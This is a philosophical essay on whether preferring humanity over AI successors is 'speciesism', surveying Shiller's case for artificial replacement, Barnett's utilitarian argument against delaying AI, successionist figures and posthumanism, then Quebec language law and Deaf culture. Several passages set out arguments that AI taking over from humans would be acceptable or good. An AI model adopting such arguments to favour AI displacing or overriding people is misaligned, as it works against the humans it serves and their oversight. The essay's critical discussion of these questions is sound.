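In April 2026, Elon Musk testified before a jury in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He described an argument he had with the Google co-founder Larry Page in 2015. According to *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* in The Indian Express, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of this insult, as Roytburg reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Musk told this story in a lawsuit he hoped to win, so it is weak evidence of what Page believes.

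*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Philosophers have mostly used the word when discussing how humans treat animals. Musk could easily answer the charge in the case he described, because anyone can object to a massacre without thinking that the victims matter more than the killers. The charge is harder to answer if nobody dies early and AIs with better lives than ours gradually take our place.

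### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should bring this about. He does not want anyone to be killed or forced to take part. People would have fewer children in each generation, or none, and would create artificial beings instead. He also leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse, and says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". His argument goes roughly like this:

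1. We will be able to create artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. We will be able to leave out our worst defects, so that their lives go much better than ours.
3. Resources are limited, and they would support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings instead of on humans.
4. We could do this at a comparatively small cost to ourselves.
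5. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
6. So we should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to artificial beings.

Shiller assumes the first premise and admits that the part about consciousness is controversial. A sceptic can deny that machines could be conscious or say that we could never know whether they are. Shiller considers both objections reasonable, especially the second, but warns that they don't answer the moral question. Anyone who relies on them would have to reconsider if scientists came to understand consciousness and found it in machines.

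The second premise is also an assumption. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and are cruel to one another. Shiller thinks designers need not pass any of this on, though they may not have that much control over what they make. One could also object that a life without obstacles would be shallow. Shiller replies that we could give artificial beings whatever obstacles are good for them, including gambling problems or bad luck in love. We do not teach children to mismanage money so that they will value being solvent later, and it would be surprising if human beings happened to have exactly the right amount of misery.

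One objection to the third premise is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch, and points out that even perfect humans would need farmland. But people and AIs may not have to compete for the same resources. A commenter on Nina Panickssery's essay *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that people with ordinary values could keep everything within a billion light years and leave the rest of the universe to those who want something stranger. Shiller would also allow a small number of humans to remain for the sake of diversity, so his argument does not strictly require extinction, though following it would leave humanity with very little.

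The fourth premise looks doubtful if Scheffler is right that much of what people value depends on other people living after them. Shiller replies that the last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. That would help with loneliness, but the cantor who wanted to pass on her melodies might still feel that she had nobody to teach. But the harm only has to be small compared with the benefit. If the artificial beings flourished for a million years, even several generations of despair might count as small.

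### The duty to future generations

The fifth premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it by starting from a principle most people accept, that we should not greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. For example, it seems wrong to ruin the climate to save money, even though different people would be born if we acted differently, so no one in the ruined world would be worse off than they would otherwise have been.

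Shiller finds it hard to separate this from a duty to make sacrifices to *improve* the future. If our choice determines who will exist, we cannot lower or raise any particular person's wellbeing. We can only choose between a worse-off group and a different, better-off one. A rule against choosing the worse-off group is then hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. He adds that most policies do some good and some harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, almost every policy would be forbidden.

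Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view can reject the premise, because replacement would benefit nobody who exists now or will exist regardless. Shiller calls the view that we owe little to future generations extreme. Frick's position does not allow such a quick rejection, because he prefers the better-off child when a couple will have one child or another. Shiller compares his argument to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's claim that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, but Shiller allows some of the possible children to be made of silicon.

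Frick would have to object to a different part of the argument, and he can. The conclusion follows only if replacing humanity would not destroy anything valuable enough to outweigh the extra wellbeing. Shiller considers this and asks what we have that artificial beings could not have too. The only obvious candidate he finds is being the product of undirected natural forces, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat this as a great virtue. But Cohen's conservative refuses to destroy *David* because it is *David*, not because it has some quality that *Eve* lacks. Looking for a special quality in humanity is therefore the wrong way to test her view, and this seems to me the weakest part of an otherwise careful argument.

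Shiller adds in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong. He acknowledges that his argument can be read as a reason to reject its assumptions, but he asks readers to set aside their attachment to humanity before they do so, because similar attachments have led people to favour their own sex or race.

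### What the usual case for delay depends on

Matthew Barnett, the AI researcher who compared AI succession to one generation replacing another, makes a related charge against people who want to slow AI down. He criticizes an argument common among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Its proponents say that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas faster progress would only make a good future arrive slightly sooner, so even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be worth a long delay. They also claim that delaying AI would reduce this risk by giving researchers more time to make it safe.

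Barnett replies by comparing AI with an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and leave no civilization behind. If AIs took over, they could build a civilization across the galaxy, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing therefore cannot assume that an AI takeover would destroy almost all future value. Barnett concludes that people who treat the two disasters alike are usually relying on a preference for the human species, whether or not they realize it.

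Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, for example by arguing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he thinks few people have made that case in detail. He also doubts that AIs will lack an inner life. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he says it would be hard for a functionalist to be confident that they will. Functionalists think that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of.

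None of this means that Barnett would be indifferent if AIs killed everyone. He says it would be a moral disaster for all the people now alive to die, even if the AIs that replaced them were just as valuable. But he cares about these people as individuals, and many of them could die of diseases that faster progress might cure. (How to compare those deaths with the risk is a separate problem.)

Barnett's argument works well against anyone who claims to be a strict utilitarian and assumes that an AI civilization would be worthless. It is much weaker against Frick, who says openly that he values humanity as well as the wellbeing of the people in it. Barnett has identified a premise that Frick accepts, but he would need another argument to show that it is a prejudice.

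Several people challenged Barnett's argument when he published it. One said that calling a view speciesist does not shift the burden of proof, because the claim that AI civilization would be as valuable as ours is itself very strong. Barnett answered that we should suspend judgment because the uncertainty is symmetrical, and AI civilization might be much better or much worse than ours. This is right if we know nothing about the AIs, but both sides think they know something. Barnett expects human data and training to shape the AIs, while his critics expect them to care about very different things from us.

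Another critic argued that a world run by beings who do not share our values will be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards these are. He suggested testing such arguments by replacing "human values" with "North American values" and seeing whether they start to sound arbitrary. Many do, and if someone said the future would be worthless unless North Americans controlled it, we would suspect prejudice, even if they sincerely loved their country.

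However, the test gives different results depending on what would be lost. If the next rulers of the world did not play baseball, a North American might be sad, but it would be parochial to call this a catastrophe. It would be a terrible loss if they felt no affection for anyone, and it would be odd to call affection a North American value. Barnett's substitution therefore helps us notice when we are defending something only because it is ours, but it does not show that this is true of everything we want to protect.

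The critic also replied that living people have obligations to the next generation and no right to give away its influence over the future. On this view, we might owe more to our descendants than to AIs even if humans are not superior. The critic admitted that these obligations become much weaker over long periods, so they may have little bearing on the year 5000.

### Williams on the human prejudice

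Finneron-Burns borrows a thought about what matters *to us* from Bernard Williams, who defended concern for human beings in a lecture and essay called "The Human Prejudice". In a summary quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams writes that many people think it makes a basic moral difference whether a creature is human, and that some philosophers call this a prejudice like racism or sexism. He thought these philosophers were making a deep mistake, which involved trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

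The idea seems to be that a bias is a departure from some neutral standard. A referee can be biased because the rules favour neither team. But the universe contains no such standard for ranking the importance of humans, whales and robots, so we do not depart from one when we favour humans. Creatures like us care about things, and we do so from our own point of view.

Williams could say this without claiming that other animals don't matter. According to the notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he held that humans as such have a claim on our attention and care in a way that other animals do not. In the notes' example, if you hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, you have a reason to help before you know whether she is clever or has much to look forward to. Most people would find it strange if a rescuer wanted to check her capacities first.

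*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against criticisms by Savulescu and Peter Singer. One of Savulescu's criticisms is that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism. This is a serious objection. A racist could also point out that there is no cosmic point of view from which black people and white people differ in importance, and this would not justify his racism. So the absence of a cosmic point of view is not enough to make a preference acceptable. Williams needs to explain from within human ethics what is wrong with racism, and then show that the explanation does not apply to preferring humans.

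Savulescu also complains that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Nobody does anything to deserve being human. If Shiller's first premise is true, a person made of cells and a person made of silicon could have the same kind of mind, and it is hard to see why the difference in materials should matter. But arbitrariness alone cannot show that a preference is wrong. Nobody does anything to deserve being your sister either, and you can still have reason to care more about her than about a stranger who is just as kind.

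Savulescu criticized Williams but later helped to write the paper by Kahane and colleagues that defends some partiality towards humanity. One can believe that a being's species gives it no special moral status and still think we may care about our own history.

### Loving a family and favouring a race

Panickssery says she opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she traces to biology. She accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires "biological meat-humans". She compares humanity to a family, and says she would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that "smarter, kinder, happier people" could take their place. She objects to successionists because they tell us to ignore this preference altogether, though she would understand someone who thought extinction was inevitable and wanted to leave something behind.

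Panickssery's view allows for a lot of change. She has no objection to chimpanzee-like ancestors slowly turning into us, if each generation endorses the next and nobody gets replaced at any particular moment. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a computer simulation that ran her family's evolution at enormous speed, as long as every generation in it really lived. She values her children for themselves, not merely as a step towards her grandchildren.

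One commenter replied that biology has also given him a preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another thought the comparison unfair, because aggression gets in the way of our other goals and a preference for humans does not. The first commenter disagreed, because he also wants happiness to exist in many forms, and a universe full of humans might leave no room for conscious AIs. Both seem right that a preference's biological origin is little help in deciding whether to keep it, so we have to look at what acting on it would do.

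The family comparison shows that impartiality is not the obvious default. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* criticizes utilitarians for giving no preference to any species, and notes that the same principle makes it hard for them to defend parents who care more about their own children. If a theory implies that a father is wrong to read his daughter bedtime stories instead of helping needier children, many people will doubt the theory.

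But humanity is not much like a family. You love your relatives partly because of what you have done together, and you have never met most living people or anyone who will be born in 2300. Panickssery's example concerns relatives who already exist and who could be replaced only by killing or sterilizing them, so it is less relevant to whether your great-great-grandchildren should be human. Adoptive parents also love children with whom they share no recent ancestor, and one of the commenters thinks people might come to love artificial beings even more than they love humans.

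Successionists use the family comparison too. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, says that AIs are like children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Panickssery would presumably compare AIs to llamas instead. The comparison cannot settle which of them is right, because they disagree about who belongs to the family.

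The comparison with racism is weak for a different reason. Racists have harmed enormous numbers of people by enslaving, excluding or killing them. Declining to create AIs that would have had wonderful lives harms nobody, because those AIs don't exist and so have no interests for us to discount. By the definition of speciesism given above, someone could want humanity to continue without being speciesist, provided she gave full weight to the suffering of any AI that did exist.

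*Should The Future Be Human?* makes a similar point with an example from history. Alexander asks whether a Native American would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans, and says this would be a very strange way to use the word. His example involves violence, but suppose instead that a Native American woman's grandchildren were free to join the colonists' society and would be richer if they did. She might still hope that her people would continue, and few of us would call her racist for that, though we would if she thought it acceptable to let colonists' children drown.

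This suggests a limit on partiality towards humanity. A mother may save for her daughter's education, but she may not steal another child's lunch. In the same way, people may have good reason to want a human future and to avoid building their own replacements. If they build conscious AIs anyway, that reason would not justify torturing them, and it probably would not justify enslaving them either. The charge of speciesism therefore becomes more serious once such AIs exist, whereas before then it is mostly a charge that people care about the wrong thing.

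### Whether the preference needs a justification

Whether someone *can* care about the wrong thing is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Moral realists think some moral claims are true no matter what anyone feels, while subjectivists think what is good depends on what people care about.

A subjectivist can prefer humanity without having a further reason to. She should still check that her preference does not rest on a false belief, such as that machines could never be conscious, and ask whether she would give it up if she saw how much it conflicted with other things she wanted. If the preference passes both tests, no further fact about value could make it mistaken. Shiller's argument would persuade her only if she cared more about how good future lives are than about who lives them.

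A realist also has to explain why humanity's survival really matters. The strength of people's feelings proves little, because people have felt strongly about many things that turned out to be bad. Humanity's survival might matter because humanity has final value, as Frick thinks, or because people have special reasons to care about a history they belong to. Realists need not be impartial. They can believe it is true that parents ought to put their own children first, and if so, it might also be true that humans ought to care especially about humanity.

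Panickssery says that she was a bit sloppy with moral language in her essay. She meant that valuing "your specific likeness" would be hard to justify as something everybody ought to maximize. She prefers her family to yours, but it would be weird for her to tell you to prefer her family too. You and she can agree that each of you should be allowed to prefer your own family, and that you both want the human species to exist. On this view, protecting humanity looks like an alliance between people who share a preference rather than the discovery of a moral truth.

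Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on *internalism about reasons*, roughly the view that you have a reason to do something only if it connects with something you already care about. On this view, Shiller must show that a world of happy AIs would contain more wellbeing and also find something in us that would make us want such a world. Savulescu calls this view disputable, and it is, since many of us think that a man who cares only about himself still has a reason not to push a stranger off a bridge.

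Subjectivism makes the preference easy to defend, but the same defense works for other preferences. If Page really wants AI to inherit the Earth, he is not making a mistake about value either. Nor is a committed racist, unless he has his facts wrong, though a subjectivist can oppose him as fiercely as anyone on the basis of what she cares about. An AI that wanted only AIs to survive would need no further justification for that, and a subjectivist who hoped to change its mind would need to appeal to something they both want.

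This drawback may matter less in practice than in theory. Most of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought that extinction would be bad, and one commenter on Panickssery's essay thinks it highly likely that most humans do not want AI to replace them in the foreseeable future. If so, those who want humanity to continue may not need to convince successionists that they are wrong, because they could outvote them if the question were put to a vote.

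Some defenders of succession are not realists. Barnett, for example, admits that utilitarianism is itself arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. He is partial to his family, his friends and many other living people, but he tries to be impartial about those who do not exist yet. He is puzzled that anyone would be attached to the species as an abstract category, and compares such a person to a nationalist who cares more about the nation's survival than about the welfare of its people.

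The comparison is uncomfortable, since nationalists have sent many people to die for their nations. But someone could love Iceland, hope there will be Icelanders in a thousand years, and still refuse to sacrifice anyone to ensure it. Barnett can't prove to her that this hope is mistaken, any more than she can prove to him that he ought to share it. He can only point out that no individual would be worse off if it went unfulfilled, and see whether she still cares, as I suspect many people would.

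### Who wants AI to take over

Few people openly defend successionism, but some of them are influential. Sutton won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, in 2025. David A. Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal essay, asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton began his answer by saying, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Price calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

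Another source of support is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a version of the Vox article about the "Worthy Successor" symposium, names several prominent sympathizers. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. This is weak evidence that either of them wants humans to disappear, because someone can like fast progress and low regulation without having thought about whether humans will still exist in a few centuries.

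Dan Faggella, who spoke at the symposium, goes further. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella thinks people are morally obliged to create a species better than their own and then make way for it. Shapiro, who once held a similar view but now disagrees, describes the people who hold such views as a "growing, but still small" group.

Even Musk has confused people about which side he is on. In October 2026, six months after telling the jury about Page, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called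 the post terrifying. But this is one ambiguous sentence, and Musk may have meant only that creating superintelligence would be a great achievement.

Other people expect AI to take control but do not want it to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who thought a superintelligence, hopefully a kind one, would rule us permanently. The employee said this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative and was more afraid of everyone dying. Someone like this may work on the same systems as a successionist, but he would presumably be pleased to learn he was wrong.

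*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionist ideas might appeal to people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could be dangerous but are speeding up its development anyway, which is hard to reconcile with seeing themselves as good people. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir would ease that tension. This explanation is plausible, but it does not settle whether the belief is false. A successionist could reply that evolution has given us an equally self-serving motive to believe that humans should go on forever.

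### Whether the label is too narrow

Torres accepts that successionism is a real movement but argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word misleads readers. AI successionists, as Torres uses the term, want to build entirely new beings that would displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley would hate this outcome but want to turn themselves into *posthumans*, for instance by uploading their minds to computers or merging with AI. If these posthumans replaced everyone else, our species would be just as extinct. Torres thinks journalists who write only about successionists will miss this danger.

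One example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he said we could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He preferred merging, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not "entities to replace them". The two statements are compatible if Altman thinks an uploaded person is still a person. Torres does not think this offers much comfort to people who want to keep their bodies.

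Torres also discusses Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limits, though he says this carries risks. Torres expects that Amodei would never publicly say our species *should* die out. To allow for people like him, Torres distinguishes the *replacement view*, on which posthumans should take our place, from the *coexistence view*, on which both could live side by side. Torres argues that coexistence is unrealistic because posthumans would run everything and would have no reason to keep ordinary people, who would use resources without contributing anything.

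This last step is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and we should not say that someone wants an outcome merely because Torres expects it to follow from what that person wants. The prediction is also rather bleak. People spend money to keep pandas alive, and posthumans who remembered being human might care at least as much about their own grandparents. But they might not, so it would be unwise to rely on their affection alone.

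Torres is right, though, that we can't tell from someone's view on *AI* taking over whether they want human beings to continue. Panickssery says she opposes succession but thinks she might accept editing herself, gene by gene, into one of her own distant descendants, if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. Someone who wants everyone to upload tomorrow may describe the result in almost the same words, as an improved version of ourselves. The two positions differ in how fast the change comes and whether people who prefer to stay as they are can refuse it.

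## Whether a culture has a claim to survive

Someone can want humanity to continue without caring which languages people speak. A Quebecker who wants her great-grandchildren to speak French has a more specific wish, and Quebec's government has passed laws to help fulfil it. These laws restrict what people may do now so that the culture will still have members after they die.

### Making sure there are future speakers

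The philosopher Charles Taylor defends such laws in *The Politics of Recognition*. When he wrote, in the early 1990s, one law kept francophones and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and a third banned commercial signs in any other language. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs, though the judges thought Quebec could reasonably require French alongside another language. Quebec re-enacted the ban under a clause that lets legislatures override some rulings for a limited period. (It has since allowed other languages on signs as long as French predominates.)

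Many liberals object to laws like these because they think a state should treat its citizens fairly without endorsing any particular idea of a good life, a view Taylor associates with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Promoting French favors people who want to stay true to their ancestors' culture over those who would rather get ahead in English. The laws also treat citizens differently, since English-speaking Canadians could choose an English school and francophones could not.

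Taylor thinks Quebec's language laws are meant to do more than preserve French as a shared resource, like clean air, for anyone who wants it. If Quebec paid for excellent French schools and every family chose English ones, the resource would be there, but the language would still die out. As Taylor puts it, "Policies aimed at survival actively seek to create members of the community". For the same reason, he is not satisfied with the philosopher Will Kymlicka's defence of minority cultures, which starts from people's need for a secure culture in which to choose how to live. Kymlicka's argument may justify helping people who are already part of a struggling culture, but French Canadians also want theirs to continue through indefinite future generations.

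Taylor thinks there are limits to what a government may do to help a culture survive. It may never infringe fundamental liberties such as free speech, freedom of religion and due process, but it may restrict less important privileges if it has a strong reason. He counts a shopkeeper's choice of language for her sign among these privileges. That seems plausible for signs, but parents who cannot choose their child's school may feel they have lost more than a privilege. Taylor identifies the fundamental liberties as those that liberals have recognized from the beginning, which does little to settle whether choosing a school is one of them.

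### Cultures and endangered species

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Multiculturalism* (1994), replies that we cannot conserve cultures as we conserve species. Rangers can save a rare frog by fencing off its pond, but a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it find it worth carrying on. Habermas argues that guaranteeing its survival would take away their freedom "to say yes or no", which they need to make the culture their own. He thinks later generations must be able to learn from other traditions or leave the one they grew up in.

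Habermas still supports protecting minority cultures. People form their identities within a shared language and way of life, so protecting individuals involves protecting these too. He thinks this can justify subsidies and powers of self-administration, and that endangered indigenous cultures have special claims because the majority took over their country. But the protection is for the sake of the members and doesn't depend on how impressive their culture is, so a minority need not show that its novels are as good as Tolstoy's.

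Habermas points out that many ways of life disappeared as Europe industrialized, including those of rural labourers, and that not all of them had committed defenders. But these are odd examples of people freely giving up a culture. Handloom weavers' children gave up weaving because power looms had made it impossible to earn a living that way, not because they had considered it and rejected it. If people would lose their income by keeping a culture, we can't infer much from their giving it up. This gives Taylor a partial answer, because a law that makes employers operate in French makes it easier for people to keep speaking it.

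Quebec's laws also do not guarantee that French will survive. A girl who goes to a French school can still move to Toronto and raise her children in English. In the same book, the philosopher K. Anthony Appiah writes that children do not start out with values of their own, so adults have to pass some on. He agrees with Taylor that a state can have collective goals. But he compares a generation that imposes its way of life on the next to parents who insist on arranging a daughter's marriage. He thinks Quebec goes too far if it requires "ethnically" francophone parents to have their children taught in French.

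Everyone in this debate therefore accepts that adults may shape children to some extent, but they disagree about how far a government may go in doing so. A government that makes it possible to earn a living in French leaves the next generation free to abandon the language, unlike one that ensures they never learn another.

### Why some Deaf people opposed implants

A baby cannot choose a culture, so someone has to choose for her. This is one reason cochlear implants caused such a bitter dispute. NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, explains that hearing aids make sounds louder, whereas implants bypass the damaged parts of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve directly. Hearing through an implant differs from ordinary hearing and takes time to learn, but many people can follow speech in person or over the telephone. According to *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear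 implant* (2022), users on average recognize 70% to 80% of sentences in quiet. Doctors want to operate early because children who are deaf in their first years find it extremely difficult to learn to speak later.

In 1990, US regulators approved cochlear implants for children over two. The National Association of the Deaf deplored the decision, and some critics compared the search for a cure to genocide. In *Defending Deaf Culture*, Robert Sparrow (2005) explains why many Deaf people objected. The capital letter marks a cultural identity rather than the inability to hear. Deaf people regard themselves as a linguistic minority, with their own languages, schools, clubs and sporting competitions, and a sizeable proportion say they would not want to hear even if they could. They also blame many of their disadvantages on how hearing people have arranged society. If everyone learned to sign, for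 example, a deaf person could talk to anybody.

About 90% of deaf children have hearing parents. A Welsh speaker can pass on Welsh at home, but most Deaf people learn their culture from other Deaf people at school or in clubs. Deaf culture therefore depends on deaf children from hearing families, and cochlear implants could keep most of them from joining it.

Sparrow first considers implants as they were when he wrote. Parents might avoid signing with their daughter so that she would work harder at speech. If the implant then failed to give her useful hearing, she might not become fluent in any language, spoken or signed. Deaf and hearing people can agree that this would be a disaster.

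He then imagines a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing and so removes this danger. On what he calls the liberal account, a culture is valuable because it gives its members self-respect and a range of choices. A deaf child should then grow up where she will have the most choices, which is almost certainly the hearing world, and refusing her the bionic ear might even count as child abuse. On the communitarian account, people can only compare the value of choices by their own culture's standards. A Deaf mother might reasonably think that belonging to a close signing community is worth more to her son than anything he could hear, and hearing parents might just as reasonably want their son to share their language. Sparrow would let both families decide.

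However, this would probably end Deaf culture. Most hearing parents would choose the bionic ear, the community would shrink, and eventually even Deaf parents would have reason to choose it, because their children would have hardly anyone to sign with. Since all of these choices could be reasonable, Sparrow objects instead to the earlier decision to fund the research. He argues that the government of a multicultural society should not pay for research that is likely to destroy one of its cultures. The bionic ear would put Deaf culture in great danger, and hearing culture does not need it to survive. He calls this a prima facie case, meaning that other considerations could still defeat it.

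In a later paper, *Implants and ethnocide* (2010), Sparrow borrows the Babel fish from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a creature that translates any language for whoever puts it in their ear. Suppose a government gives one to every child in a poor linguistic minority. The children can now study and work in the majority language, and within a few generations hardly anyone uses their grandparents' language. Sparrow says this lets us imagine a culture being destroyed without any of its members becoming worse off.

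However, Sparrow says that the remaining speakers in the example have fewer and fewer opportunities as their community shrinks, so someone with a person-affecting view could object on their behalf. Even if the government compensated them so well that they had no complaint, Sparrow would still think that the world is poorer whenever a culture disappears. He finds it much harder to say whether this could justify giving up policies that benefit individuals. Cohen's conservatism about value would also count the disappearance as a loss, but it doesn't specify how much that loss weighs against a child's prospects.

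### What the child stands to lose

Some defenders of implants appeal to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future, which means that parents should not close off options the child may want as an adult. A girl who receives an implant as a baby can still learn to sign when she is ten, even if she never signs like a native. If she doesn't receive one, she is unlikely ever to speak well. Habermas's concern for the freedom to say yes or no seems to support the implant for the same reason.

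A newborn with hearing parents also does not belong to Deaf culture yet, so an implant cannot remove her from it. Deaf adults have good reason to want more people to sign with, but this does not seem to give them a claim on someone else's child.

The child's interests also support teaching her to sign. Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a deaf bioethicist quoted in Pacific Standard's *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, calls language deprivation "a serious moral harm" and thinks that living with only partial access to language is harmful too. If a child with an implant catches three quarters of what people say in a quiet room, she will miss much more in a noisy classroom, where signing could help her. Sparrow doubts that parents who have invested so much in an implant and speech therapy will also take the time to teach their child to sign, though he admits he may be wrong. He also suggests that a person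 who tries to belong to two cultures is not a full member of either, but many people in Montreal who live in both French and English would probably disagree.

The child's interests also weaken Sparrow's argument about research. If the government had refused to fund it, some children who can now hear would have grown up deaf, partly so that Deaf culture would have enough members. Sparrow replies that parents have a weaker claim to government help in developing a technology than to be left alone when they use it. That is true, but even a weak claim may be enough when the alternative is to withhold a treatment from children for other people's benefit. Deaf people have a much better claim to support that does not deprive any child of hearing, such as schools that teach in sign language.

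### Implants and sign languages since the dispute

Parents largely settled the matter in practice. Sparrow noted in 2010 that many were choosing implants, so Deaf institutions had to welcome the children or risk becoming irrelevant to them. The National Association of the Deaf had already dropped its strongest criticisms of implants in 2000 and emphasized informed choice instead. Pacific Standard's *Do Deaf Babies Need to Be Fixed?* reports that over 95% of American newborns have a hearing test within their first year. Doctors can also operate earlier. In December 2025, the manufacturer MED-EL announced in its *Press Releases* that its implant was the first approved in the United States for children as young as seven months.

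By the end of 2019, people had received about 736,900 cochlear implants worldwide, including 65,000 in American children, according to NIDCD. The number of recipients reached a million between 2021 and 2022, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. *Trends and Incidence of Hearing Implant Utilization in Italy* reports that cochlear implant procedures in Italy rose from 537 in 2001 to 1,595 in 2023.

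*Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* estimates that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide had a cochlear implant in 2019, and no more than 20% even in high-income countries. One obstacle is cost, which totals $40,000 to $60,000 without insurance in the United States. But many profoundly deaf people lost their hearing late in life, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common implants are among deaf babies, on whom Deaf culture depends.

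Cochlear implants do not yet restore normal hearing. Sparrow expected them to keep improving, but *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* reports that speech recognition in quiet with a single implant has stayed at about the same level since the early 1990s, though it has improved in noise. Some writers have argued that Deaf culture is safe because children with implants will go on signing. Sparrow answers that this is true only while the implants remain imperfect. He thinks genetic testing is a further threat, because parents who choose a hearing embryo run no risk of leaving a child between Deaf and hearing cultures.

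Sign languages have meanwhile gained official status. New Zealand made its sign language an official language in 2006, Britain gave British Sign Language legal recognition in 2022, and South Africa made its sign language official in 2023. Pacific Standard reports that American Sign Language is popular with hearing college students, who take it as a foreign language. This is encouraging, but a sign language could have official status and popular classes even as fewer children grew up using it all day.

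### What international law protects

UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage comes closest to protecting cultures themselves. It covers oral traditions, performing arts, rituals and crafts, as well as language as a vehicle for this heritage. States that join agree to keep the heritage on their territory viable, for instance by documenting, teaching and reviving it. Taylor would presumably approve, since teaching a craft to children helps create future members of the community that practises it.

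But the convention covers a practice only if the communities concerned recognize it as part of their heritage and it is compatible with human rights. It also describes heritage as something that communities constantly recreate, which is closer to Habermas's view than to the idea of preserving a culture unchanged. A government could use the convention to justify funding a school of traditional puppetry, but could hardly use it to stop puppeteers' children from choosing other careers.

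Article 30 of the 2006 United Nations disability convention entitles disabled people, on an equal basis with others, to recognition and support of their "specific cultural and linguistic identity, including sign languages and deaf culture". Another article requires states to help people learn sign language and to promote the linguistic identity of the deaf community. The convention protects Deaf people as disabled people, a label that many of them reject.

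These rights belong to people. A government that refused to support sign language would violate them, but parents who chose an implant would not. If every family made that choice, Deaf culture could end without anyone breaking the treaty, because nobody would be left whose identity the state had failed to support. The disability convention protects access to a culture as long as somebody wants it, and the UNESCO convention goes further only by committing states to help keep practices alive. The 1948 Genocide Convention would not help either, because its drafters considered including cultural genocide and left it out.

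### When no other human culture is left

A child who grows up outside Deaf culture still grows up in another one, and a family that stops speaking French in Canada will probably speak English. Habermas seems to assume such an alternative when he says that later generations should be free to set out "for other shores". In the future where healthy people leave everything to machines, there is no other culture to grow up in. If parents no longer teach their children to compose or to argue about justice, the children cannot learn it from the neighbours. They may be content, but in this respect they resemble the girl whose implant failed and whom nobody taught to sign. The child's interests, which are a reason for implants, are here a reason to keep the culture.

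Someone might reply that these children could join the machines' culture instead. That would depend on whether they could take part. A child with a good implant can argue with her hearing classmates and sometimes win, whereas people in that future would at most be an audience. (How AI might make human cultures more alike before then is a separate matter.)

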